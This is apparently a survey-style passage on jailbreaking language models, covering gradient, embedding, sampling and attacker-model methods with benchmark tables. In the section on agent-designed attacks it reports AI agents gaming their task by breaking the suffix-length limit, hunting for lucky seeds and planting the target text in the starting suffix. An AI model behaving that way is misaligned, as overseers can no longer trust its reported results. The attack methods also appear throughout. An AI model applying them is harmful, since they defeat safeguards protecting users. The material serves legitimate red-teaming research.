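All these methods can minimise the token-forcing loss and still fail as jailbreaks, because that loss measures only the opening of a reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that made the model start with the chosen opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed its reply harmlessly.

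The researchers call such a loss inconsistent, because lowering it doesn't necessarily make the attack more successful. Even an attack that optimises it perfectly could fail. The loss can also undervalue successes, since some models refused in their first sentences and then gave the answer. A low success rate with this loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

*TACS* (2026) traces the same mismatch to GCG's candidate-selection step. Always picking the candidate with the lowest loss can favour suffixes that lower the loss slightly and briefly but don't produce more harmful answers. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

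Some remedies keep a fixed opening. AdvPrefix (2024) looks for openings that the model is fairly likely to produce and that usually lead to a full answer when the attacker places them at the start of its reply. TAO-Attack adds a term for refusals to the loss in the first stage of its search:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x) + \alpha \log p(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x).$$

Here $y^{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal the model gave earlier, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on that refusal. The loss now falls when the opening becomes more likely or when the refusal becomes less likely.

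### Rewarding the whole answer

Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with the answers that the model actually gives. A judge model assigns each answer $y$ a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is, and the attack maximises the average reward:

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is the probability of getting a harmful answer. But the attacker can't simply send a gradient back from the judge to the prompt, because the model draws discrete tokens in between. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, gets round this by sampling $K$ answers and adding up the gradients of their log-probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

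$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\,\nabla \log p(y_i\mid x).$$

Each answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers. Suppose the cooking assistant gives one apple pie recipe, with a reward of 0.9, and three refusals, each with a reward of 0.1. The recipe gets a weight of 0.8, and each refusal gets about −0.27. The search then favours swaps that make this recipe more likely and these refusals less likely. The target changes as the model's answers change. The token-forcing loss is the special case in which the attacker always uses one fixed answer with a reward of 1.

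A well-trained model only refuses at first, which would leave the attack with nothing to reward. So the attack uses up to four answers per step: the usual forced opening, a randomly sampled answer, the model's most likely answer and, once the search has found one, the most likely harmful answer so far. The table shows success rates in percent on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, forced opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, forced opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
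|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The new REINFORCE objective helped in all ten comparisons, and with GCG it roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 3. For GCG, the same judge supplied the rewards and scored the final answers, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. That probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the PGD runs used a different judge for the rewards and still improved. Each REINFORCE step takes more computation, but on Llama 3 the REINFORCE attacks still beat ordinary GCG at most running times, even though GCG had up to 5,000 steps.

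The difference was larger against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful output. On a version of Llama 3 with this defence, GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the search started from the undefended model's harmful answers, but this figure covers only requests on which the attack had succeeded against that model.

A further experiment on Llama 3 tested the gradient and the objective separately. The rule for choosing which candidate to keep mattered most. When the researchers proposed swaps at random and used the REINFORCE loss to choose among them, the attack did much better than ordinary GCG. Gradients still helped, because random proposals did worst under either selection rule, but the gradient of the old token-forcing loss worked well enough for proposing swaps.

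REINFORCE-GCG showed none of this advantage in the equal-compute test on random text, where its average final loss of about 16 was among the worst. For that test, Panfilov and colleagues had replaced its judge with a count of matching tokens, which gives almost no guidance when the model never produces any of the target.

### Larger models

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran plain GCG on three open models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion weights. They used AdvBench and harmful coding requests written by GPT-4o. A reply counts as a success under the looser measure if it contains no typical refusal phrase, and under the stricter one if GPT-4o judges it harmful. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

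| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Success fell steeply as model size increased, and Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated losses that are harder to minimise. But the three models come from different companies and had different safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. In the REINFORCE paper's results, plain GCG did slightly better on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma than on the 2-billion-parameter one. It also succeeded far more often on Vicuna 1.5 than on Llama 2, although Vicuna 1.5 is derived from Llama 2 and is the same size.

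The search also tested only 20,000 candidates (200 steps with 100 candidates each), less than a tenth of the number in the 2023 experiments. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an opening such as "Sure, here is" may be a poor target.

The same paper tests T-GCG, a variant that borrows from simulated annealing by sometimes accepting a worse candidate to escape dead ends. If two candidates have losses of 2.0 and 2.1 and the "temperature" is 0.1, it picks the worse one about 27% of the time. Tan and colleagues report T-GCG results only on Llama-3.2-1B. At the better of two settings, it raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 68.7% to 73.6%. The share that GPT-4o classified as harmful fell from 39.9% to 37.8%, which is within the variation between runs.

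### AI agents that rewrite the attack

In March 2026, five months after Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks unreliable, Panfilov and colleagues published the first version of *Claudini*. They used AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, to improve these attacks. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the program that searches for jailbreaks rather than writing jailbreaks itself.

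The agent started with the code and results of the published attacks. In each round it proposed a new variant, implemented it, ran it on a computing cluster and read the resulting loss. Every variant had the same FLOP budget and suffix length. The researchers then tested the variants on targets the agent had never seen.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads messages and decides whether they violate a safety policy. The attack had to make it label a harmful request as safe. An attacker who fools such a filter still has to jailbreak the model behind it. In the revised edition, the best agent-designed attack succeeded on 32 of 40 held-out queries (80%) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 19 (48%) for the best baseline. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

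For the second target, the agent developed its algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using only the random-token task. The researchers then ran the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted data. The attack had to make the model output "Hacked" when a user had asked for something harmless. The best agent-designed attacks succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, and the strongest tuned baseline succeeded on 82%. Only the algorithms carried over from the small models, and the search for each suffix still used Meta-SecAlign-70B's own gradients.

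In both tasks the attacker's whole goal is to make the model produce the forced text, so there is little gap between reaching a low loss and succeeding. The results show that a better optimiser can defeat models on which GCG mostly fails, but they don't measure how often the same optimiser would get a chat model to give a full harmful answer.

The size of the lead also depends on the baselines. The first edition reported 40% against at most 10% for the baselines on the safeguard model, and 100% against 56% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. On random targets, the two best agent-designed attacks reached an average loss of 1.85 over five models, against 2.51 for tuned I-GCG. On Llama-2-7B, however, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, no better than plain GCG's 4.15 and worse than tuned GCG's 3.05.

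Most of the gains came from recombining published methods. The agent merged ideas from two or more attacks, kept the strongest combination and then adjusted its settings. Most of the versions it produced were these adjustments. The few newer ideas were mainly ways to help a search that had stopped improving. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm, but they regard the result as a lower bound on what agents can do. In their set-up, the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a human researcher would look at partial results and learn from failures along the way.

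Other agents had mixed results on the random-token task. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude, GPT-5.5 beat the best tuned baseline by a smaller margin, and GLM-5.1 did worse than that baseline. Some agents also cheated. After about 95 versions on the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, searching for lucky random seeds and starting each run from the previous best suffix. These tricks cut the loss on the training query but didn't help on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 put the target text into the starting suffix, which was possible because the suffix was longer than the target. The researchers left that version out of the main comparison and told the agent to stop using the trick.

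## What can attacks on embeddings do that attacks on text cannot?

Attacks on embeddings can use inputs that no text produces. The attacker feeds vectors straight into the model, so the search doesn't have to produce real tokens. The attack often needs only about ten steps, while GCG takes several hundred, and it works on some models that resist attacks on text. But the attacker needs the weights, or some other way to put vectors into the model.

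### Gradient descent without rounding

In the usual version of the attack, the request stays as it is. The attacker adds a few vectors after it, starting from the embeddings of an arbitrary text, and moves them by gradient descent on the token-forcing loss. Such vectors are also known as a soft prompt. If $r$ is the request, $e$ stands for all the added vectors and $\alpha$ is the step size, each step is

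$$e^{(t+1)} = e^{(t)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}(r, e^{(t)})\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every coordinate moves by the same amount. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that the attack also works without the sign function but takes about ten times as many steps.

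In the earlier example, a small step moved "tea" from (1.0, 0.0) to (0.95, 0.2), and rounding undid it. An embedding attack skips the rounding, so the model receives (0.95, 0.2), the loss falls by an estimated 0.43, and the next step continues from there. The gradient also predicts the effect of each step more accurately than in GCG, because the step is a small move rather than a jump to a distant token.

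The attack also changes far more of the input at once. Llama-2-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so 20 added vectors have 81,920 coordinates. Suppose the gradient entries average 0.01 in size and each step moves every coordinate by 0.001. One step then lowers the loss by about 0.8. If the gradient stayed the same, nine steps would make the target opening about 1,600 times as likely while moving no coordinate by more than 0.009.

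In a 2023 test, Schwinn and colleagues used an embedding attack to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the chosen opening for every AdvBench request. The attack took 8.8 steps on average, each with one forward and one backward pass. That is about 18 passes, compared with the equivalent of about 257,000 for a full 500-step GCG search. GCG often succeeds before its last step, so the typical gap is smaller. However, the test checked only for the opening, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating one phrase.

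### Success rates and computing time

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, February 2024) tested the attack on four open models, including Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. A reply counted as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrase. The table gives success rates in percent with 20 added vectors. For the shared vectors, the researchers optimised one set on half of the AdvBench requests and tested it on the other half.

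| Model | Separate vectors, first reply with the target opening | Separate vectors, any of 20 replies | Shared vectors, final step | Shared vectors, any of 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68.5 | 100 | 79.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 95.8 | 100 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 93.3 | 97.9 | 83.8 | 98.1 |

On Llama-2, the embedding attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of replies per request. With one reply, it was modestly higher than the 56% Zou and colleagues had reported for GCG, but the embedding attack was much faster.

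In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on HarmBench requests and used a judge model to evaluate the replies. With up to 20 replies per request, the attack succeeded on every request against Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2, the much larger Llama-3-70B, and versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with circuit breakers. They compared it with three text attacks that apply to all of the smaller models: GCG, the AutoDAN that uses a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. None of the three got a harmful answer from the Llama 3 with circuit breakers, and none succeeded on more than 23.3% of requests against the Mistral with circuit breakers. A fourth text attack, which needs a handwritten template for each model, reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2, but the researchers had no template for the models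 with circuit breakers.

The embedding attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 213 to 2,216 seconds for the text attacks. The embedding times probably don't cover the whole search. The researchers allowed 2,000 steps on the models with circuit breakers, which would take about a minute on a processor that sustained 100 trillion FLOPs per second. The success rates may also overstate how well the embedding attack works. According to the paper's appendix, the model was given the request, the vectors and the target opening before it generated each answer, so it apparently didn't have to write the opening itself.

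The same paper compares the attack with fine-tuning that removes the safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations gave a success rate of 88.8% on new requests. A shared set of vectors matched that rate after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20. In the February edition, which used a different set of requests, the vectors took 30 steps to match fine-tuning and reached 93.6% after 90. The embedding attack used less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers. But the comparison used only one fine-tuning recipe, with little data, so it doesn't show how well fine-tuning could do.

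### Information a model was trained to forget

Developers sometimes use further training, called unlearning, to try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions, such as who Harry's godfather is, and chose target openings that gave no hint of the answers. Without an attack, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. With the attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly at least once.

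That figure includes answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers. When the researchers decoded only the final layer, as in a normal chat, the best result was 25.5%.

Vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions also produced correct answers to 28.6% of the others. The search did not use those other questions, so the vectors could not have contained their answers, and the knowledge must have come from the model. Without this result, one could object that the attack might put the answers into the model, since a few thousand freely chosen numbers could easily encode a name.

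Repeated tries account for some of the recovery. Drawing 100 random answers to each question from the unlearned model, without any attack, produced the right answer for 27.8% of the questions. Each answer was more likely to be right with the attack, where 9.7% of the replies that began with the target opening were correct, compared with 3.6% of the random draws. Combining the two methods produced the right answer for 38.2% of the questions. The original model scored 34.5%, but it had only one try per question.

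Adding more vectors made the results worse. With shared vectors, recovery fell from 30.9% with one vector to 25.5% with 20. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the search reaches the target opening without improving the answer that follows. When vectors had moved further, the text was also less fluent and fewer answers were correct.

A second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. The researchers taught these facts to Llama-2, then used two standard methods to train it to forget 1% of them. The attack raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter answers, because a reply can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong. A preliminary experiment on Llama-3-8B tested shared vectors on passages from the first Harry Potter book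 that the search had not used. The vectors raised the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text from 0.11 to 0.22.

### Newer attacks and newer models

*Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) describes another attack on embeddings, which looks for the dimensions that respond most to harmful content and weakens them with a linear transformation. The paper reports an average success rate of 88.61% on five open models, and 77.39% on models with additional safety training.

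*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the vectors of the request itself instead of adding new ones. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this, presumably because they feared it would destroy the request's meaning. The attack adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the original vectors. The changes were so small that rounding every vector to its nearest token gave back the original request, word for word, on all four models in the study. Most of the answers stayed on topic. When a judge model scored the answers, the attack succeeded more often than an attack that adds vectors, a search-based attack called BEAST, and a current implementation of GCG. Some of this success comes from extra tries, because the attack restarts up to three times with a different target when the reply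 still looks like a refusal.

An attacker who can change the embeddings may not need gradients. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026), Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues added random noise to the request's vectors, ran the model, and tried again with new noise if it refused. They compared this with other attacks on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, another standard benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one reply was harmful. Every method got 20 replies per request, except that the noise attack continued past 20 if it had not yet succeeded.

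| Model | No attack | I-GCG | Optimised vectors | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | 100 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the noise attack needed 1.8 tries on average. Without noise, 20 tries worked on 8% of the requests, so repetition alone can't explain the attack's success. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most resistant, and its hardest request took 160 tries.

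Dubey and colleagues find it remarkable that the model still understands the request, since on three of the models the noise was more than twice as long as the embeddings it was added to. This may be partly because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the direction from one token to any other. A noisy "tea" therefore usually stays closer to "tea" than to "coffee".

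The comparison probably understates what gradients can do. On Mistral-7B, the optimised vectors did worse than no attack at all, which suggests that the settings were poor or that the vectors disrupted the answer. Schwinn and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate with the same kind of attack on an earlier Mistral. The judge also counted partly harmful and repetitive answers as successes, and the benchmark includes borderline requests such as a personal treatment plan for a patient. Still, the results suggest that being able to change the vectors may matter more than having the gradient, at least on small models. These six models have at most 9 billion weights, and the largest model in any experiment described here is the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 from 2024.

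### Who can use these attacks

A chat window or an ordinary API accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself, so an outsider has nowhere to enter the vectors. Rounding the vectors to real tokens doesn't help. Schwinn and colleagues found that the resulting text no longer worked, and rounding the vectors from Li and colleagues' attack gives back the original request, which the model refuses. An attacker also can't optimise the vectors on an open model and use them directly on a closed one, because each model has its own embedding space.

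There are partial exceptions. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone who redistributes an open model can store a harmful vector in the file as the embedding of an ordinary token, which typed text can then trigger. Attackers can also use images, though computing how to adjust the pixels still takes gradients. If a company let outsiders submit vectors but withheld the gradients, the noise attack would still be possible.

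An attacker who has the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so an embedding attack adds little to what they can already do. An embedding attack is faster than retraining, needs no training data and leaves the weights unchanged. However, in the comparison by Dubey and colleagues, two attacks that edit the model's internals succeeded on an average of 91.3% and 93.7% of requests, compared with 81% for optimised embedding vectors.

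### Use in testing and training

The attack may be more useful to defenders. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so the best attack with free vectors is at least as strong as the best attack with the same number of tokens. If $E(s)$ stands for the embeddings of a suffix $s$ with 20 tokens and $d$ is the length of each vector, then

$$\min_{e\,\in\,\mathbb{R}^{20\times d}} \mathcal{L}(r,e)\;\le\;\min_{s\,\in\,\{1,\dots,V\}^{20}} \mathcal{L}(r,E(s)).$$

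A model that kept this loss high for all vectors would therefore also keep it high for all suffixes of that length. A failed search doesn't prove that the loss is high for all vectors, because the search may have missed the minimum. But gradient descent on vectors is much less likely to miss it than a search over tokens is, so the attack is a good worst-case test.

The embedding attack can also quickly produce examples for adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. At about an hour each, 10,000 full GCG searches would take one processor more than a year, while the same number of nine-step embedding attacks would take about 40 minutes. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Casper and others in which training on continuous attacks also made language models more robust to kinds of attack that the training had not included.

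Gradient descent can also adjust the embeddings of incoming prompts to make the answers safer, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) shows. On five models with 1 to 20 billion weights, this method removed nearly all the answers that a safety check had flagged, typically within two gradient steps.

### Does failing on vectors mean failing on text?

A model can fail when attacked with arbitrary embedding vectors and still be safe against text. The possible 20-token suffixes are isolated points in a space of 81,920 dimensions, and the region that produces harmful output may contain none of them. The 2024 results on Llama 3 with circuit breakers are consistent with this, since three text attacks failed on every request while the embedding attack always succeeded. The small embedding changes that Li and colleagues found don't refute it either, because the only text that close to the original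 request is the request itself.

The objection matters little for a model with public weights, because an attacker can use vectors directly. It has more force for a closed model, but a successful vector attack still shows that the model can produce the answer, and a better text attack might elicit it. This partly happened with circuit breakers, where GCG did much better once Geisler and colleagues changed its objective to reward the whole answer.

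Schwinn and colleagues also found an indirect way to turn an embedding attack into a text attack. They attacked Llama-2 through its embeddings and then asked it to write jailbreaks in plain language, which it otherwise refused to do. These texts succeeded on 43.6% of new requests, with 200 texts for each request. But Llama-2 was already vulnerable to text attacks, so this doesn't show that the method would work on a model that resists them.

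An unrestricted embedding attack is also a poor way to compare models, because it succeeds against nearly all of them. Measuring how far the vectors have to move before the attack succeeds might distinguish models better, but in February 2024 Schwinn and colleagues left open whether that distance is related to a model's robustness.

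## How do attackers search without gradients?

Attackers without gradients propose changes to a prompt, test them on the model and keep the ones that work. GCG also spends most of its computation on such tests, because its gradient ranks token swaps poorly. Without the gradient, the attacker needs another way to propose changes and another way to compare prompts. The table lists the main methods in order of how much of the model's output the attacker must see.

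| Method | What the attacker must see | What guides the search | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Probability of one chosen word | Whether that probability rises | Up to 10,000 per run |
| Beam search | Probabilities of next tokens and of a chosen opening | The model's own predictions, then the loss | About 350 to 8,800 |
| Fixed templates | Text | Nothing, since a person wrote them beforehand | 1 to 8 |
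| Repeated sampling | Text | Chance | 100 to 10,000 |
| Attacker model | Text | The target's replies, often with a judge's scores | About 20 to 100 |
| Trained attacker | Text | A judge's scores for earlier prompts | Up to 512, plus training |
| People | Text | Experience and the target's replies | Varies widely |

### Search with output probabilities

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses random search. The attack adds a 25-token suffix to the request, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and sends the result to the model. If the reply is now more likely to begin with "Sure", the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the old suffix. It repeats this process up to 10,000 times. In the pie example, the attack would keep a change that raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1% to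 0.2%, although the assistant still refuses nearly every time.

To help the attack, the researchers also wrote a template that surrounds every request with rules for the reply, and they often started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The table shows the percentage of 50 AdvBench requests for which GPT-4, acting as judge, gave an answer the top score. A dash means the researchers did not report this percentage.

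| Model | Template alone | Template and random search | Same, starting from an easier request's suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | – | 100 |

The search accounted for most of the attack's success on the Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no search. The 72% success rate on GPT-4o comes from a template the researchers adapted to that model because their standard one had a 0% success rate. They also warn that GPT-4, as the judge, can give a top score to an answer that wouldn't be useful to an attacker.

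The attack depends on what the API returns. OpenAI's models returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough because a suitable prompt could usually bring "Sure" into the top 20. Noise in those probabilities was a bigger problem. Anthropic's Claude models returned no probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on them. They instead used an API feature that let users write the start of Claude's reply, and reported a 100% success rate with no search.

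Providers can also remove the access these attacks need. Two earlier attacks relied on a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. Newer closed models return few or no log-probabilities, so random search of this kind is now probably most useful on open models.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents BEAST, an attack that builds the suffix one token at a time using beam search, keeping several unfinished suffixes at once. With a beam of 15, it draws 15 likely next tokens from the model for each of 15 suffixes, giving 225 longer candidates. It scores each candidate by how likely it makes the chosen opening of the reply, keeps the best 15 and repeats until the suffix has 40 tokens. The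 suffixes are more readable than GCG's because their tokens come from the model's own predictions.

BEAST, given one minute per request on a single graphics processor, succeeded on 89% of 100 AdvBench requests against Vicuna-7B, 83% against Mistral-7B and 9% against Llama-2-7B. A request counted as a success if at least one of five replies contained no typical refusal phrase. By that standard, 43% of the requests succeeded against Mistral-7B without any attack. On Vicuna-7B, a beam of 3 reached 66% in ten seconds, and a beam of 15 reached 98% in under three minutes.

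BEAST has to score a response opening that the attacker supplies, which closed APIs generally don't allow. In practice, the attacker therefore needs the model's weights and could use them to compute gradients too, so BEAST's main advantage is speed.

### Templates and repeated sampling

An attacker who sees only text can avoid searching by using a fixed template. Once someone has found a way to disguise a request, such as a code-completion task or a cipher, anyone can reuse it for new requests. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested three published sets of five to eight templates on 200 HarmBench requests and five models. The code-completion templates worked on 90.7% of requests on average and the ciphers on 88.5%, but the invented-scenario templates worked on only 24.1%.

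Some of these rates may be too high, because the judge was a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, decided against this type of judge because they found it can flag a harmless reply that merely repeats a disguised request. In their code-completion tests, the rates from such a classifier and from a general language model used as judge differed by up to 40 percentage points, in both directions.

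Repeated sampling relies on chance. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) introduced an attack that randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalisation, sends it, and repeats with new changes until a reply is harmful or the budget runs out. Refusals do not influence later changes. With 10,000 samples per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% against Claude and 0% against Gemini. With 100 samples, the attack still succeeded on 50% against GPT-4o, for $9, and 41% against Claude.

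Both the random changes and the number of tries matter. With 500 tries each, Hughes and colleagues got success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high with randomly changed requests as with the unchanged request. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so each success depended partly on random sampling of the model's output.

The success rate grows slowly with the number of samples because some requests are much harder than others. If $p_b$ is the chance that one try succeeds on request $b$, the expected success rate after $N$ tries on each of $n$ requests is

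$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_b)^{N}\Big].$$

If each try at a request has a $p_b$ = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. With $p_b$ = 0.01%, it is only 1% after 100 tries and reaches 63% after 10,000. Attackers therefore succeed on the easy requests first, and most of their later tries are on the hard ones.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth in attack success rate (ASR) with the number of samples, $N$, to a power law, $-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N) = aN^{-b}$, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model. Forecasts for 10,000 text samples, based on the first 1,000, were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. It also argues that the faster rise other researchers had seen at very large $N$ was due to the limited number of requests in the tests. A forecast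 for ten times as many samples may still be useful, but there is less reason to trust one that goes much further.

Best-of-N still works on small open models with no added defence. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported success on 92% of 100 HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B, 89% against Llama-3.1-8B and 62% against Gemma-2-9B, with 100 tries per request. When they added SAGE, a defence that has the model assess each request before answering it, those rates fell to 0%, 3% and 0%.

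They then kept the 100 tries but replaced the spelling changes with a single code-completion disguise. Despite SAGE, this worked on 22% of requests for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. The shares with usable detail were 8%, 24% and 1%. Every try used the same prompt, so the successes depended on random variation in the model's output, including its assessment of the request. In a related test on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but the attacker still got at least one harmful answer for 12 of the 100 requests.

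### Attacker models that revise their prompts

A refusal often hints at why a prompt failed, and another language model can use that hint to revise the prompt. In PAIR (2023), an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score for it, and writes a new version. If the cooking assistant refuses because desserts are off limits, the next prompt might present the pie as a lesson in making pastry. TAP, from the same year, develops several revisions at once as branches of a tree and drops the unpromising ones.

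These methods need few queries because each revision is a complete idea instead of a random change. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites fewer than 20 queries for PAIR, and a success rate of up to 94% for TAP on GPT-4o with 30 queries. Success rates vary a lot between target models, and Andriushchenko and colleagues cite only 10% for PAIR and 4% for TAP on Llama-2-7B. With a small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, and up to 100 queries, He and colleagues measured 78.5% for PAIR and 85% for TAP on GPT-4o. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, PAIR reached 41% and 30.5%, and TAP reached 58% and 22.5%.

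The number of queries to the target doesn't include calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and places it inside another task, averaged 98.7% on the five models in the same study with only 3.9 queries to the target. But it may call the attacker model many times before it queries the target, since it first checks whether the rewritten request still has the harmful meaning.

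Stronger attacker models need less guidance. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, as attackers. Each got one set of instructions and then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets without further help. In PAIR the target sees only the latest prompt, but here it saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless questions and build up gradually. The attackers used flattery or built rapport in 85% of their messages and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%.

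The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 requests got an answer with the highest harm score from at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target. With ten turns per pair, each request had up to 360 chances. The results for single targets, each counting a success by any of the four attackers, are more informative:

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring answer (%) |
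|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 61 |
| o4-mini | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3 |

When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly raised that rate for most targets.

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models gets better at breaking the safety training of earlier ones. Their experiment can't test this, because it had only four attackers, all released around the same time. Capability alone also didn't make a model an effective attacker. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, largely because it revealed its strategy to the target or confused its role with the defender's.

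### Attackers trained on their results

PAIR's attacker model starts afresh with every new request. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker's weights, making prompts that earned a high reward more likely. This training uses gradients of the attacker's own model, so it doesn't require access to the target's weights. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes "investigator agents" trained this way. Some with only about a billion weights can jailbreak much larger models.

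Reinforcement learning usually needs fresh replies from the target at every training step. In *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (June 2026) proposed Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), which reuses old replies. The attacker is LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in missing words in a text in any order. It writes many short prompts for each request, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. IHO then pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and trains the attacker to prefer the better prompt in each pair. The improved attacker writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

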